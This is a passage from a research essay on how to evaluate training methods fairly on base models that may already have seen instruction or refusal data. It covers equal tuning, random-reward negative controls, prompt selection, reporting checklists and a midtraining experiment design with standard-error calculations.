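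Wang and Heckel conclude that many published gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. Their data fits that view, but the equalising step is itself a form of RLVR. Shao and colleagues had already shown that majority-vote rewards and single-problem training each raise the Qwen model's score by more than 25 points. The experiment therefore shows that, for a model that almost any RLVR improves, other tuning methods add little beyond a low-compute one. Wang and Heckel saw a similar pattern in Llama models, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to Qwen.

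Wang and Heckel checked whether training on the test questions had caused overfitting by training on half of MATH-500 and testing on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same. This rules out simple overfitting during their own training, but not memorisation from pretraining, because Qwen's pretraining data would have included both halves.

### Equal tuning in alignment research

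Equal tuning is harder to apply to alignment, because the data used to equalise the models may teach the behaviour under study. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues faced a version of this problem. They tested their models on five of the six benchmarks in a public leaderboard and left out IFEval, which measures instruction following, because they were studying base models. Preparing every model equally for IFEval would have meant instruction-tuning them all.

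In the earlier example, a clean base refuses 10% of harmful requests and an exposed one refuses 45%. Researchers could train both on refusals until each refuses 95%. The two bases would then look equal, but methods A and B could raise the refusal rate by at most five points. The experiment was meant to measure how well each method teaches refusal, but it would compare them on models that already refuse almost all harmful requests.

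Two models can also score the same after tuning and then diverge again with further training, as happened in *Safety Pretraining*. Models can still score differently after the same tuning, as Akter and colleagues' did.

A more modest version equalises the format and leaves the behaviour alone. Before measuring refusals, a researcher could train each base model on harmless requests and answers. The models should then all answer questions and stop at the right point, so differences in refusal would be less likely to come from confusion about the task. People should write the answers, because Xie and colleagues found that even chatbot-written articles can make a model follow instructions better. The researcher should also measure refusals before this training, because fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken them.

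This controls for familiarity with the format of a conversation. It doesn't control for earlier training on refusals, which a matched midtraining run can.

### Runs that should show no gain

A negative control keeps the training procedure but removes the useful signal. Ettinger and colleagues ran one for RL-Zero, the variant of Olmo 3 trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. For the main experiment, they gathered mathematics problems, removed any that overlapped with the evaluation or earlier training data, and dropped those that the base model solved in all eight attempts, which left 13,300. With correct rewards, scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions rose sharply in the first few hundred steps and then more slowly.

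The team then repeated the training with random rewards, following Shao and colleagues' procedure. Scores on every benchmark stayed flat or fell. Ettinger and colleagues take this as evidence that they had removed test questions from the training data, because random rewards might otherwise have brought out memorised answers.

The strength of this evidence depends on how often random rewards improve a contaminated model. If they visibly helped 80% of contaminated models and 10% of clean ones, a run with no gain would multiply the odds of contamination by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. These figures are invented, and the true rate for contaminated models may be much lower. The control also needs several runs, because the effect of random rewards varied widely between Mao and colleagues' runs.

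The result is much weaker evidence about prior tuning. Olmo 3 Base was trained on documented instruction data and thinking traces, and random rewards still didn't help it. A model can therefore pass this test after training on more than a million assistant conversations. Conversely, Mao and colleagues saw gains on newly generated problems, so a model can fail the test without having memorised any answers.

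Another experiment by the Olmo team shows that prior tuning still affected what reinforcement learning could do. The team applied RL-Zero training to two early midtrained models. The one with too little reasoning data did not start writing longer answers or learn habits such as checking its work or backtracking. The null result with random rewards therefore doesn't prove that the base is clean, because the effect of RL still depended on the midtraining mix.

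Negative controls for alignment methods have to remove the right signal:

- For DPO, the researcher can swap the preferred and rejected responses in a random half of the pairs. Any improvement that remains can't come from the preferences.
- For instruction tuning, pairing each instruction with another instruction's response removes the match between them but keeps the assistant's style. Hewitt and colleagues' response tuning suggests that much of the improvement could survive, so this control tests only whether the pairing matters.
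- For training on documents about good AI behaviour, the control should be equally long documents about AI that favour no particular behaviour. OpenAI's test of alignment midtraining shows why ordinary web text isn't enough, since documents about misaligned AI sometimes helped as much as documents about aligned AI.

### A fair prompt for the base model

A base model also needs a good prompt before its score can serve as a baseline. The Olmo team chose a simple prompt for each subject based on how often the base model solved problems within several attempts. Simple prompts worked much better than chat templates, which use formatting that the team had mostly kept out of midtraining. The team also removed special formatting from the test prompts, such as the instruction to put the answer in a box. Without these steps, some of the gain from later training would have come from learning the template,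 as happened when Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math with an unsuitable template.

The researcher should choose the prompt using questions that are not in the test set. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 50% with each of 20 prompts. On a test of 500 questions, each measured score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 prompts would score about 4 points above its true accuracy, which would make the method under test look worse by comparison. The researcher should also run a similar prompt search for the tuned model.

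As with URIAL, a strong prompt can show what the base model is able to do but not where it learned to do it.

### What a paper should report

Developers could remove much of the uncertainty by publishing more about their data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that developers should disclose how far their training data overlaps with the tests they report results on, because outsiders can't measure this overlap directly without the data. The same argument applies to instruction data. A developer could report the number of instruction tokens, which models generated them and the training stage at which they were added, without releasing the text.

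Until developers do so, a paper that uses a released base model should state:

- the exact checkpoint, and whether it comes from before or after midtraining;
- what the developer has disclosed about instruction data, synthetic text, filters and distillation, with "undisclosed" wherever nothing is known;
- the latest date of both the web data and any synthetic data;
- which checks for prior tuning the researchers ran, and the results;
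- the prompt for the base model, and how the researchers chose it;
- the number of training runs for each method and each control.

The wording of the conclusion matters as much as the list. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 models which of two objects was more similar to a third and compared the answers with people's. Models labelled as instruction-tuned matched people significantly better than those labelled as base. The paper summarizes this as "instruction tuning leads to greater alignment", where alignment means similarity to human judgements.

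The labels "base" and "tuned" don't support such a direct causal claim. Some of the base models may have been trained on instruction data, in which case the comparison was partly between more and less tuned models. All the models also received a prompt describing a helpful assistant, which could affect base and tuned models differently. The result is still informative about models as developers release them, since that doesn't require knowing their training data.

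Other claims can be narrowed in the same way:

| Experiment on models with unknown data | Claim it supports | Claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Method A raises refusals in one base model | A raised refusals in this checkpoint | A can teach refusal to a model that has never seen it |
| A base model already shows sycophancy | The behaviour was present before the declared post-training | The behaviour comes from human writing |
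| A beats B on one base model | A beat B on this checkpoint | A is the better method |
| Models labelled instruction-tuned score higher | Models released as instruction-tuned scored higher | Instruction tuning raises the score |

### A design that measures the interaction

To test whether prior tuning changes the ranking of two methods, a researcher has to vary the tuning deliberately. For methods A and B that teach refusal, the experiment could run as follows.

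1. Take Olmo 3 7B at the end of its first training stage.
2. Midtrain three pairs of copies, using a different random seed for each pair. In each pair, one copy gets instruction data that includes refusals, and the other gets the same number of tokens of human writing on the same subjects.
3. Tune every copy with A, with B and with a negative control, four times each. Keep the untuned copies as baselines.
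4. Test all the models on harmful requests and on harmless requests with similar wording, using prompts chosen on separate questions.

For each copy, let D be A's average score minus B's. The estimated interaction is

average D for the exposed copies − average D for the control copies.

Its precision depends on two kinds of chance. Let σ be the standard deviation between tuning runs on the same copy, and τ the standard deviation of the true difference between A and B across copies midtrained with different seeds. (This τ has nothing to do with Kendall's.) With K pairs of copies and m runs of each method per copy, and treating all the copies as independent, the standard error is

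√[ (2/K) · (τ² + 2σ²/m) ].

More tuning runs shrink only the second term. If σ is 3 points and τ is 2, three pairs with four runs per method give a standard error of 2.4 points. One pair with twelve runs per method takes the same 48 runs of A and B, but its standard error is 3.3 points and it can't be used to estimate τ. The 15-point interaction in the earlier refusal example would be obvious with three pairs. A 5-point interaction would be only about two standard errors, which isn't convincing with so few midtraining runs.

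The midtraining should be affordable for a well-funded academic group. If costs fall in proportion to model size, a 100-billion-token run on the 7-billion-parameter model would cost about $8,000, and six runs would cost about $48,000. With 10 billion tokens per run, the total would be about $5,000, but the exposed copies would train on a tenth as much instruction data.

The researcher should analyse the refusal rates both as percentages and as log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). A ceiling can shrink one method's lead in percentage points even if its lead in log-odds stays the same, so an interaction on one scale may vanish on the other. A reversal of the average rates appears on both scales, because the method with the higher rate also has the higher log-odds. If method A wins on the exposed copies and method B wins on the controls, the paper should report both rankings and state which kind of base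 model each applies to.
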